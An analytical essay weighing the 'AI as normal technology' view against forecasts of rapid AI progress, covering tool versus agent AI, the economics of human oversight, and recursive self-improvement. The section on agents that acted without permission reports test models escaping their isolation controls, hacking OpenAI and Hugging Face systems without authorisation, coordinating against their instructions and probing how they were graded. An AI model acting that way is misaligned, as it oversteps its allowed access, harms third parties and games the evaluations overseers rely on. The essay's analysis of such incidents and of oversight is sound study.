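The claims about goal-setting and supervision describe an employee about as well as they describe a coding agent, yet nobody calls an employee a tool. Employees have aims that come from outside the job, can refuse an order, and are legally responsible for what they do. The word "tool" therefore also implies that a thing has no goals beyond those people give it, which nobody had to specify for earlier machines.

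Whether a machine complements workers depends on demand for what they produce as well as on the machine. A nail gun helps the carpenter who holds it, but if people want no more houses than before, builders will need fewer carpenters. Tractors were tools, and they still replaced farm horses. Keeping AI entirely under human direction will not by itself protect anyone's job.

### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's agents

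The distinction between tool AI and agent AI became prominent in 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute appeared to neglect this distinction. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another.

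Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool summarises the result for a person, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate these steps in almost all modern software, and that people should expect AGI to be a tool by default. Such a system would have no wants, and so no reason to trick its user.

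This design guarantees that a person approves every action, but the approval may be a weak safeguard. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* collects several reasons. A summary can leave out the drawback that matters most to the user, or present it attractively. People also check less as they come to trust a system, as drivers do when they follow their satnav without thinking. Even Google Maps changes the world through the drivers who follow it, and it can make traffic worse when each of them takes the route that looks fastest. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, adds that the best plan available to a tool's owner may be to let the AI do the work, in which case a tool that reported the best plan accurately would recommend being made into an agent.

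Branwen's first objection is economic. If checking takes up a share h of the time a job needs, removing the check multiplies speed by

1 / (1 − h)

If an AI system needs 50 minutes for a job and a person needs 10 minutes to check the result, removing the check makes the process 1.2 times as fast. If the system needs only 5 minutes, removing the check makes the process three times as fast, and if it needs 30 seconds, 21 times as fast. The speedup from removing people therefore grows as AI gets faster, even if they still catch as many mistakes. Finding enough supervisors can also be difficult. Branwen cites the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

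Firms also have to consider what mistakes cost. A check is worth keeping if

cost of the check < chance that it prevents a mistake × cost of that mistake

A $20 check that prevents a serious mistake in one job out of 100 pays for itself if the mistake would cost more than $2,000. If the AI improves until it makes a tenth as many mistakes, the threshold rises to $20,000. Better AI would therefore replace human checkers first where mistakes cost the least. A firm also has little reason to pay for a check if the damage would fall on somebody else. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to persist.

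His best example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters left most of the play to several programs and won by choosing well among their suggestions. By about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

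Aviation is a weaker example. Branwen notes that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and he doubts that a human pilot makes flying safer on balance. But accident figures don't include the crashes that pilots prevent, so they can't show whether he is right.

Branwen puts more weight on the argument that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can act to gather information. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment or look something up. Coding agents, for example, run a test and use the result to decide what to try next. This undermines Karnofsky's separation of planning from action, because the plan depends on results that come in along the way, so a person can't approve a complete plan beforehand. A person could approve each step instead, but would have to keep up with hundreds of them.

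Branwen gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool because an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice. He adds that the agent must have enough experience to learn when acting does not help. The proof also covers only performance on the measure the designers chose. If an agent finishes its task by damaging someone else's computer, and the measure leaves out that damage, the agent still counts as the better system.

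Products have moved in the direction Branwen predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says AI companies are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. But people still supervise AI where doing so saves time, as programmers did in the *SWE-chat* study. Branwen's argument is therefore a good guide to what companies will try to sell, but less reliable on how closely customers will supervise it.

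### Libraries, markets and agents

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents (*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Science, 2025). They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses knowledge about production into one number, and a language model similarly compresses a vast body of text. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

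Farrell and colleagues use the word "agent" for something that can perceive and act on a changing world, revise its understanding of that world and devise new goals. They write that large models only sample and generate text and images, and that making the models bigger will not turn them into agents. But they allow that an artificial system could one day have an agent's abilities.

Their description fits a model on its own better than it fits the products of 2026. A coding agent combines a model with software that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. The combination acts on its surroundings and adjusts to what happens, but it is much less clear that it devises its own goals.

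In May 2026 Farrell and Shalizi, two of the four authors, restated the argument in *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". Karnofsky calls a program an agent if it carries out the action it rates highest. Self-motivation is a much stricter test, so a coding agent can meet Karnofsky's definition and fail Farrell and Shalizi's, even if everyone agrees about what it does.

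Their comparison also offers less reassurance about control than it may seem to, because no one sets a market's goal or approves its steps. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks that reduced the economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the 2008 financial crisis was building. They also point out that protections such as deposit insurance and securities regulators took sustained effort to create. If AI resembles a market, it has no intentions but may still be beyond the control of any one person or firm.

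Farrell and colleagues say the effects of cultural and social technologies differ markedly from those of steam or electricity, so a forecaster who agrees with them would use the history of print and bureaucracy as the reference class for AI. They think this makes AI's potential impact larger, but they don't claim to know whether it will match that of print.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a tool

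Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a tool partly to describe present systems and partly to recommend how people should treat future ones. They also predict that people and organisations will keep most of the control.

In passages that AI Futures Project quotes in its reply, "AI as Normal Technology" proposes auditing systems before they go into use and at intervals afterwards, and monitoring them so that people can step in when needed, without requiring a person to approve every action. It also endorses the security principle of least privilege, giving a system only the access its task requires. This is closer to how a crew supervises an autopilot than to how a carpenter uses a hammer.

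Their other main argument is that human ability grows with its tools. They think what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, so it is a mistake to ask whether AI will become more intelligent than people. Technology has greatly increased human power without much change in human biology, and they expect AI to increase it further. On this view, the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI.

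One defense of this is that a person with an AI system can always leave a decision to the system, and so can never do worse than the system alone. But that is true only if the person knows when not to interfere, and chess players eventually lost games because they interfered when they should not have. Branwen's proof that an agent can't do worse than a tool has the same form and the same weakness, because the agent has to know when not to act.

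The argument is also true almost by definition if everything the AI can do counts as an ability of its user. An executive who approves every recommendation without understanding it has gained power in this sense, but adds nothing to the decision. Control depends on whether the executive can recognise a bad recommendation. That ability doesn't automatically grow as the AI improves, and it may shrink if the executive gets out of practice.

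Critics can also object that even if people should remain in control of AI, it does not follow that they will. AI Futures Project agrees that control matters early on, while AI is close to human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI stayed weak and unagentic, but it doubts that AI will stay that way. In ordinary computer security, defenders assume that their own software is not plotting against them, whereas an intelligence agency also has to make sure that its employees are not working for the enemy. On this view, audits and restricted access are adequate only while the AI is not a capable adversary.

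To turn the prescription into a forecast, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that someone will act on it. They argue that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using, and they also point to regulation. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast.

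Both reasons are real, but they have limits. A firm will avoid mistakes that lose it money but take less care over those that harm others. The curbs on trading came after the crash, and they worked as a remedy because the damage was limited and markets could recover. So the history of regulation supports a forecast that people will regain control after moderate failures, but it is much weaker evidence about a failure too large to recover from.

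### Agents that acted without permission

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. Without authorisation, they then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

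The early public account gave few details. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, quotes Helen Toner, the head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who wanted OpenAI to disclose far more so that others could learn from the case. In August METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, published an outside review. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the review found that the agents coordinated with one another although they were supposed to work separately. Some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as the testers intended, and the agents looked for other ways to satisfy the test. In September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and Anthropic has also had incidents.

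Those who see agency in these events stress that nobody wrote the steps the agents took. When the intended way to complete their task was blocked, the agents found another that no one had authorised. *Aren't AIs just tools?* used earlier, milder examples to argue that a system able to plan and carry out its own escape may no longer be just a tool. It also argues that developers can't just choose to make a system docile, because training it to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Many AI safety researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly as well, which would make later incidents more common and more damaging.

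Security specialists have mostly blamed the incidents on poor engineering and oversight. They say the company did not take basic precautions, and that the incidents do not show that AI has reached a new level of hacking skill. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures other important issues. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the attack on Hugging Face with the Morris worm of 1988, which a graduate student wrote to measure the size of the early internet. Because of a bug, the worm spread uncontrollably to about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The essay argues that people should expect such accidents as technology gets more complicated, and even welcome them, because they give institutions time to prepare for deliberate attacks.

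The worm, like Knight Capital's software, shows that a program can cause widespread harm without wanting anything. But the worm followed instructions its author had written, and an expert could have found the bug by reading them. The agents worked out what to do during the test, so no one could have predicted their actions by reading OpenAI's code. This makes them harder to supervise, whether or not anyone calls it agency.

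Much of the disagreement comes from asking different questions about the same event. Safety researchers ask whether a better-aligned model would have held back when the controls failed, while security specialists ask whether better controls would have stopped the same model. The answer to both questions can be yes, because an incident may require both a misaligned model and weak controls. The two explanations conflict mainly in what they predict. If poor precautions were the main cause, incidents should become rarer as companies adopt known methods. If the main cause is how training shapes the models, incidents should continue even at careful companies and get worse as the models improve.

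Narayanan and Kapoor try to combine the two readings in their September 2026 essay, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. But they also say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and will take new research, usable tools and changes in how companies operate. In 2025 they had argued that keeping control required neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. The new position doesn't contradict that outright, since steady research may be enough without a breakthrough, but they are now "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capability only on the condition that companies and governments make the right investments.

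The incidents show that setting an agent's goal does not guarantee that it will pursue the goal by acceptable means. OpenAI chose the task, and the agents sought a good result in ways that OpenAI would have forbidden. The incidents do not establish how often agents would act this way in ordinary use. The models in the July case had reduced safeguards and were taking a test of hacking skill. Nor do the incidents show that the agents had lasting goals of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation was grading them, an aim that came from the test.

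### Why a forecast depends on supervision

The claim that people set AI systems' goals is a poor basis for forecasting the size or speed of AI's effects, because it has been true in nearly every case so far, harmless or harmful. People set the goals of Google Maps, Knight Capital's software and OpenAI's agents. The claim would become informative if AI systems started to form lasting aims of their own, or if people let them own and run companies.

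Economic forecasters are trying to predict, among other things, whether AI will complement human work. Someone who assumes that it will, and concludes from this that employment will hold up, is arguing in a circle.

A forecast depends most on whether people keep supervising AI. As long as they have to check what AI does, the time this takes limits how fast AI can change an industry. Checking also gives people work and a chance to stop a mistake before it spreads. If they stop checking, faster models lead directly to faster change, and harm can grow before anyone notices. People can stop checking without deciding to give up control, as happened at the software firm that automated much of its code review once people could not keep up.

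If people keep supervising AI, most of the normal-technology view's forecast about speed and control can hold even if AI becomes much more capable. Workers could still lose their jobs, since one person may be able to check what ten people used to produce. Whether supervision lasts depends on how the cost of checking compares with the cost of the mistakes it prevents. AI is making checks look more expensive relative to the work itself, and checks will look less necessary as AI makes fewer mistakes. Making companies liable for what their agents do would encourage them to keep checking, because they would have to pay for damage that they could otherwise leave to their victims.

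## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Most delays in a technology's spread arise between the people who make it and the people who use it. Inside an AI company, these are largely the same people, so engineers can use a new model as soon as it works. One of the first things they use it for is building the next model. Dynamos did not design their successors, so the history of electricity has no equivalent to this.

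Recursive self-improvement matters so much to the trajectory view because, if AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, even a correct extension of the past trend could underestimate progress. AI Futures Project calls this its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. In its 2025 reply to them, it expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that earlier judgements about what AI cannot do would no longer matter.

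People use the term for very different things. Narayanan describes the two extremes in his July 2026 keynote (transcript published by AI as Normal Technology). At one extreme, a language model proposes many small changes to an AI system's design or data, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", since software has tuned the settings of other software for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI.

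Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask the narrower question of whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. Fully automated research would not guarantee this, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, automated researchers could slow down just as human ones would. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

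### The growth model

Economists describe this race between effort and difficulty with a short equation. Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much developers get out of a given amount of computing power, and let S be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × S^L × A^(−B)

where k is a constant. L measures the returns to effort. If L is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress 1.6 times as fast, because people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. B measures how much harder ideas become. If B is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate each time the software doubles in quality.

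As long as people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it, better software provides more researchers on the same chips. In the simplest case S grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(L − B)

Progress then accelerates if the ratio r = L/B is above 1. The ratio is the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles once.

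The table shows two cases in which L is 0.7 and the first doubling takes eight months. B is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

| Doubling of software quality | Time it takes if r = 0.7 | Time it takes if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 2nd | 9.8 months | 7.0 months |
| 3rd | 12.1 months | 6.1 months |
| 5th | 18.4 months | 4.6 months |
| 10th | 52.0 months | 2.3 months |
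| All ten together | 20 years | 3 years 10 months |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. If r were exactly 1, every doubling would take eight months and all ten would take six years and eight months.

In the second case the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about five years. Nothing can improve infinitely, so the equation must stop holding before then. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If the code already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can improve by a factor of two at most. A value of r above 1 today therefore implies a burst of progress whose size depends on how far away such limits are.

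A value below 1 does not rule out a burst either. Suppose that switching to AI researchers immediately raised research effort tenfold. With L at 0.7, progress would be five times as fast, and every time in the table would shrink to a fifth. Even with r at 0.7, the software would improve a thousandfold in about four years, although each doubling would take longer than the one before. Someone living through the start of such a burst could find it hard to tell whether progress would slow down or keep accelerating.

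### What researchers know about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If both tripled every year, r would be 1. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might arrive, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, in its 2025 work on the speed of such an explosion. Both cases in the table fall well within that range.

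*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and its estimates also range from below 1 to above 1. Taken at face value, they make a self-sustaining burst plausible, or at least hard to rule out. But Ho and Whitfill stress that the estimates rest on very poor measures of both effort and results.

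Those measures differ enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain in AI software efficiency, which range from 1.5-fold for pretraining small models to tenfold for all stages of development. If research effort triples each year, r is about 0.4 using the first figure and 2.1 using the second. The data on effort are also unreliable, because headcounts at AI companies usually include people who do no research.

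Other industries are a limited guide here. From farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research, which shows that B is above zero, meaning ideas get harder to find. But r could still be above 1. Research effort in those industries grew only when someone paid for more of it, so we can't learn from their history what happens when a product adds to the research that improves it.

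### Experiments need computing power

The equation also counts only thinking as research effort and leaves out experiments, which need chips and take up much of AI researchers' budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. Even a million automated researchers would have to wait for chips to become available before they could test their ideas.

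How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measure this substitution with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers with more time to think can make up for missing experiments, for example by designing better experiments or running smaller ones. If σ is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping unless computing power also increases. The table shows how total research effort changes when computing power stays fixed and the two inputs start with equal weight.

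| Elasticity of substitution σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above 1, runaway growth still requires r to exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, the condition is stricter, and with equal weights r has to exceed 2. When σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and runaway growth is possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off runaway growth.

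They get opposite results from two versions of their model. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to salaries. In the baseline version σ is 2.58, so thinking replaces computing power easily. The other version assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the best current model, so each experiment needs more computing power as models grow. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which thinking cannot replace computing power at all. Better software would not relieve the resulting shortage, because it would increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the models they imitate by the same factor.

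The study has only 27 observations from four companies, too few to settle which version is right. It also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on experiments as on training, whereas Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on training. Assuming the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. This is especially true of the second, which effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never grew.

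Cunningham and colleagues discuss separate evidence that progress in software depends on hardware. This research shows that many improvements in AI methods help mainly in very large training runs. A company that stopped adding computing power to its training runs could keep inventing better methods but gain less and less from them.

More capable AI can bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, so a chip shortage need not last. But this loop is much slower than one that runs entirely in software, because it depends on factories, power stations and building permits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to press reports that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

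People could also remain the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) presents a model that leaves out computing shortages and treats the tasks in AI research as complements, so that each limits the value of the others. It separates gains in efficiency, which provide more AI labour for the same computing power, from gains in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. When tasks are complements, extra AI labour helps less and less because more work has to wait for human researchers. A company that made its models a hundred times cheaper to run but no better at choosing experiments would soon reach this limit.

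### The argument over "speed limits"

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, that AI's effects depend on deployment, would apply even if computing power were unlimited. They also argue that AI can learn some of what it needs only outside the laboratory, where there are limits on how fast it can learn.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Engineers developed both by repeating a loop in which a better system gathered better data, which then improved the system. For cars the loop took more than two decades, because each version had to be safe enough before a company could put more cars on the road. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people. Societies do not let anyone scale those up quickly, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not think they should.

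AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them after ten or twenty hours of practice, so any natural limit on how fast something can learn to drive must allow very fast learning. Self-driving cars took decades because AI needs far more data than a person does, and the project sees no reason why later AI systems should not learn from as little data as people do, or less. It adds that ChatGPT takes part in a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a more efficient learner might learn a lot about society from them.

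This answers the claim about learning well, but the claim about safety less well, because learning to drive and showing that one drives safely require different amounts of evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in a million miles, its maker needs about three million miles without a crash, however quickly the car learned. Narayanan makes a similar point about medicine, where clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years and involve thousands of patients. An AI system that learns from less data could choose better drugs to test and so need fewer trials, but each trial would still have to run long enough to show whether the drug works.

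Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more papers on AI mean more progress. They point to a study of over a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining recognition in fields that publish more. AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. Automated researchers trained on the same literature might do the same. AI Futures Project accepts that this could happen, but points out that AI research seems to be moving very fast anyway.

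Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take a gradually larger part in AI development, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The project also expects no such moment, and its curves are continuous, though they become very steep. Even a very steep curve is gradual over short enough intervals, so the word "gradual" distinguishes the two positions only if someone attaches a number of months or years to it.

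Narayanan said in the keynote that he takes the prospect seriously but is not very worried about it. He treats self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy and superintelligence as separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. He thinks a company could achieve self-improvement in the laboratory, and that it might greatly improve qualities a program can check, such as speed and efficiency. He does not expect it to produce creativity, which nobody knows how to test properly. People refine their understanding of a problem while working on it or after sleeping on it, which he says today's AI systems cannot do. He offers these ideas about creativity as hypotheses that still need evidence.

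Cunningham and colleagues model much the same possibility. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising code, which feed back into AI research, from "broad" ones, which produce economic value. The narrow loop can accelerate by itself, bringing breakthroughs in software and mathematics while progress in messier fields stays slow. Research at AI companies would then speed up, while most other firms would notice little change.

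But the separation might not last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system, while optimizing for a benchmark score, could discover methods that let AI learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use. A laboratory can measure how much data a model needs, so automated research should be good at reducing that amount. AI Futures Project thinks the speed limits depend on this same obstacle. If self-improvement overcomes it, Narayanan's four dimensions are more closely connected than he expects.

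Narayanan allows for that outcome, and gives self-improvement as an example of a discontinuity that could make the framework no longer useful. By his own reasoning, someone who thinks a self-sustaining loop is likely within a few years has reason to give the framework less weight.

### How much AI research AI now does

Most of the evidence comes from the companies that would benefit if people believed it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed figures. The last row of the table comes from a post Anthropic published that September.

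| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Company records |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024) | 8 (spring 2026) | Company records |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Claude judged the sessions |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3 times (May 2025) | About 52 times (April 2026) | Fixed in-house test |
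| Suggested a better next step than the researcher | 51% (November 2025 model) | 64% (April 2026 model) | Claude judged the suggestions |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic's models rated the work |

Every figure is self-reported, and in half the rows an Anthropic model did the grading. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's 2025 trial is a reason to be cautious about such estimates, because programmers in it believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

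The speed-up test gives the clearest result. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, so the newest model is far beyond human level at this task. It is also an ideal task for AI, because the goal never changes and success is measured by how fast the code runs.

The figures on next steps come closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked what the model would have done instead. Because the sample includes only moments when researchers had gone wrong, the 64% figure does not mean that the model usually has better judgement than a researcher. Comparing models with each other is more useful, although with 129 cases each percentage could be off by about eight points either way. "Leading" a piece of work does not mean doing it alone, because people still supervised it.

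Anthropic has also let agents run a research project from beginning to end. It had them study how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, an AI safety problem for which it could define a worst and a best possible score. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between those scores in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined working hours, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the question and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

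Anthropic, however, found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress. The growth model helps explain how large gains for individual researchers can produce only a modest change in pace. With L at 0.7, a fourfold rise in research effort makes progress only about 2.6 times as fast, and scarce computing power or slow decisions would reduce that further. METR's outside estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has since reached a sustained doubling.

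OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this on its own measurements and said that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. A system that needs this much help can be useful, but it is well short of the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028.

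The best independent test so far has agents attempt something closer to original research. In the keynote, Narayanan described a project that gives agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem that other researchers have already studied in a paper that is not yet public. The agents therefore cannot copy the answer, and people who have thought about the problem for months can judge the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues report two such cases. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both pieces of research. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on the one problem it attempted.

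Two cases are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on one approach may judge another harshly. Still, the pattern matches Anthropic's account of its own models, which it says carry out well-specified experiments as well as skilled people do but are far worse at choosing goals.

That weakness may matter less if most research is routine. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, which is work Claude does well. If choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' time and AI takes over the rest, each person could direct up to 20 times as much research, though limited computing power would probably keep the gain below that. The theory of successive S-curves also suggests that routine improvements run out unless rare new ideas arrive.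 If so, faster routine work would exhaust each idea sooner without bringing the next one closer.

### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues try to put a number on the loop as a whole. The simple model assumed that research effort doubles whenever software quality doubles. They replace this assumption with two measurable steps, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software) > 1

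They take r to be 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both seem to have tripled each year. For the last term they use Epoch's index, on which each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI meets that standard by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out in February 2025, when there was little sign that AI helped engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had since made them four times as productive, the gain was about 9% a point. A gain of 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. The loop therefore appears too weak to sustain itself, even using the fourfold figure, which the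 researchers consider very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point.

However, the conclusion depends heavily on r. The next table shows the result for other estimates of yearly software progress from their own list, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
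|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (early training of the largest models only) | 0.8 | 18% |
| Threefold (the estimate they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| Tenfold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. This is unlikely, because it requires both the highest estimate of software progress and an inflated estimate of productivity to be right. But it shows that the distance to the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty about where it lies.

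The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from barely helping to writing most of the code, so the latest gains per point are probably larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running its own coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. It must have started at 1% or less, but companies do not usually give scarce chips to tools that don't help. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is strengthening and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

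The pace of progress does not reliably show whether AI's self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a single number, similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. In the model, AI development can pass this point before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without reaching it, for instance because companies are spending more. Determining whether it has been passed would require data such as how much computing power each company devotes to AI systems that do research and how much of its progress those systems produce. Companies publish very little of this.

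## What evidence would tell the two views apart

AI companies publish little of the data that would show whether AI has begun to drive its own progress, and much of what they do publish fits both views. An observation favours a view only so far as that view made it likelier than its rival did. For someone comparing the two views,

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the odds are those of the trajectory view against the normal-technology view. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observation if the trajectory view is right, divided by its chance if the normal-technology view is right.

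The table applies this to someone who starts undecided, at 50%, and looks at what has happened by the end of 2028. The probabilities are illustrative and come from neither camp.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Chance on the trajectory view | Chance on the normal-technology view | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the trajectory view moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmarks saturate | 85% | 75% | 1.1 | 53% |
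| They do not | 15% | 25% | 0.6 | 38% |
| The pace of AI research doubles and stays doubled | 50% | 5% | 10 | 91% |
| It does not | 50% | 95% | 0.5 | 34% |
| An AI company announces such a doubling | 60% | 33% | 1.8 | 65% |

Both camps expect benchmark saturation, so even impressive scores should hardly change anyone's mind. A sustained doubling of the pace of research would remove most of the doubt about the trajectory view. If no such doubling has happened by 2028, that would be weaker evidence against the view, because even its supporters can't be sure of one by then.

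The last row assumes that a company would announce a doubling 90% of the time if it had happened and 30% of the time if it had not, perhaps because its staff overestimated their own productivity. Because the measurement is so unreliable, an announced doubling is much weaker evidence than an actual one.

The 5% may also be too low. Narayanan now accepts that a company might achieve self-improvement in the laboratory while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Someone who shares that view might put the chance of a doubling at 25%. The ratio would be 2, and the undecided person would move only to 67%. A better test of that version is how quickly faster research produces large effects outside AI companies.

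### The search for a quick test

The July 2025 workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society behind closed doors. The two camps were in effect looking for observations with a high likelihood ratio, and they found none. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's account of the workshop, explain part of the difficulty. Participants kept talking past one another because they had different pictures of how AI would automate AI research:

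- AI does a growing share of the research, which becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive.
- AI's share grows in the same way, but the improvements are too small to keep the process going, and capabilities level off early.
- AI automates some activities, such as coding and running experiments, while those it can't automate limit the overall pace.
- Research moves very fast, but it keeps needing new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

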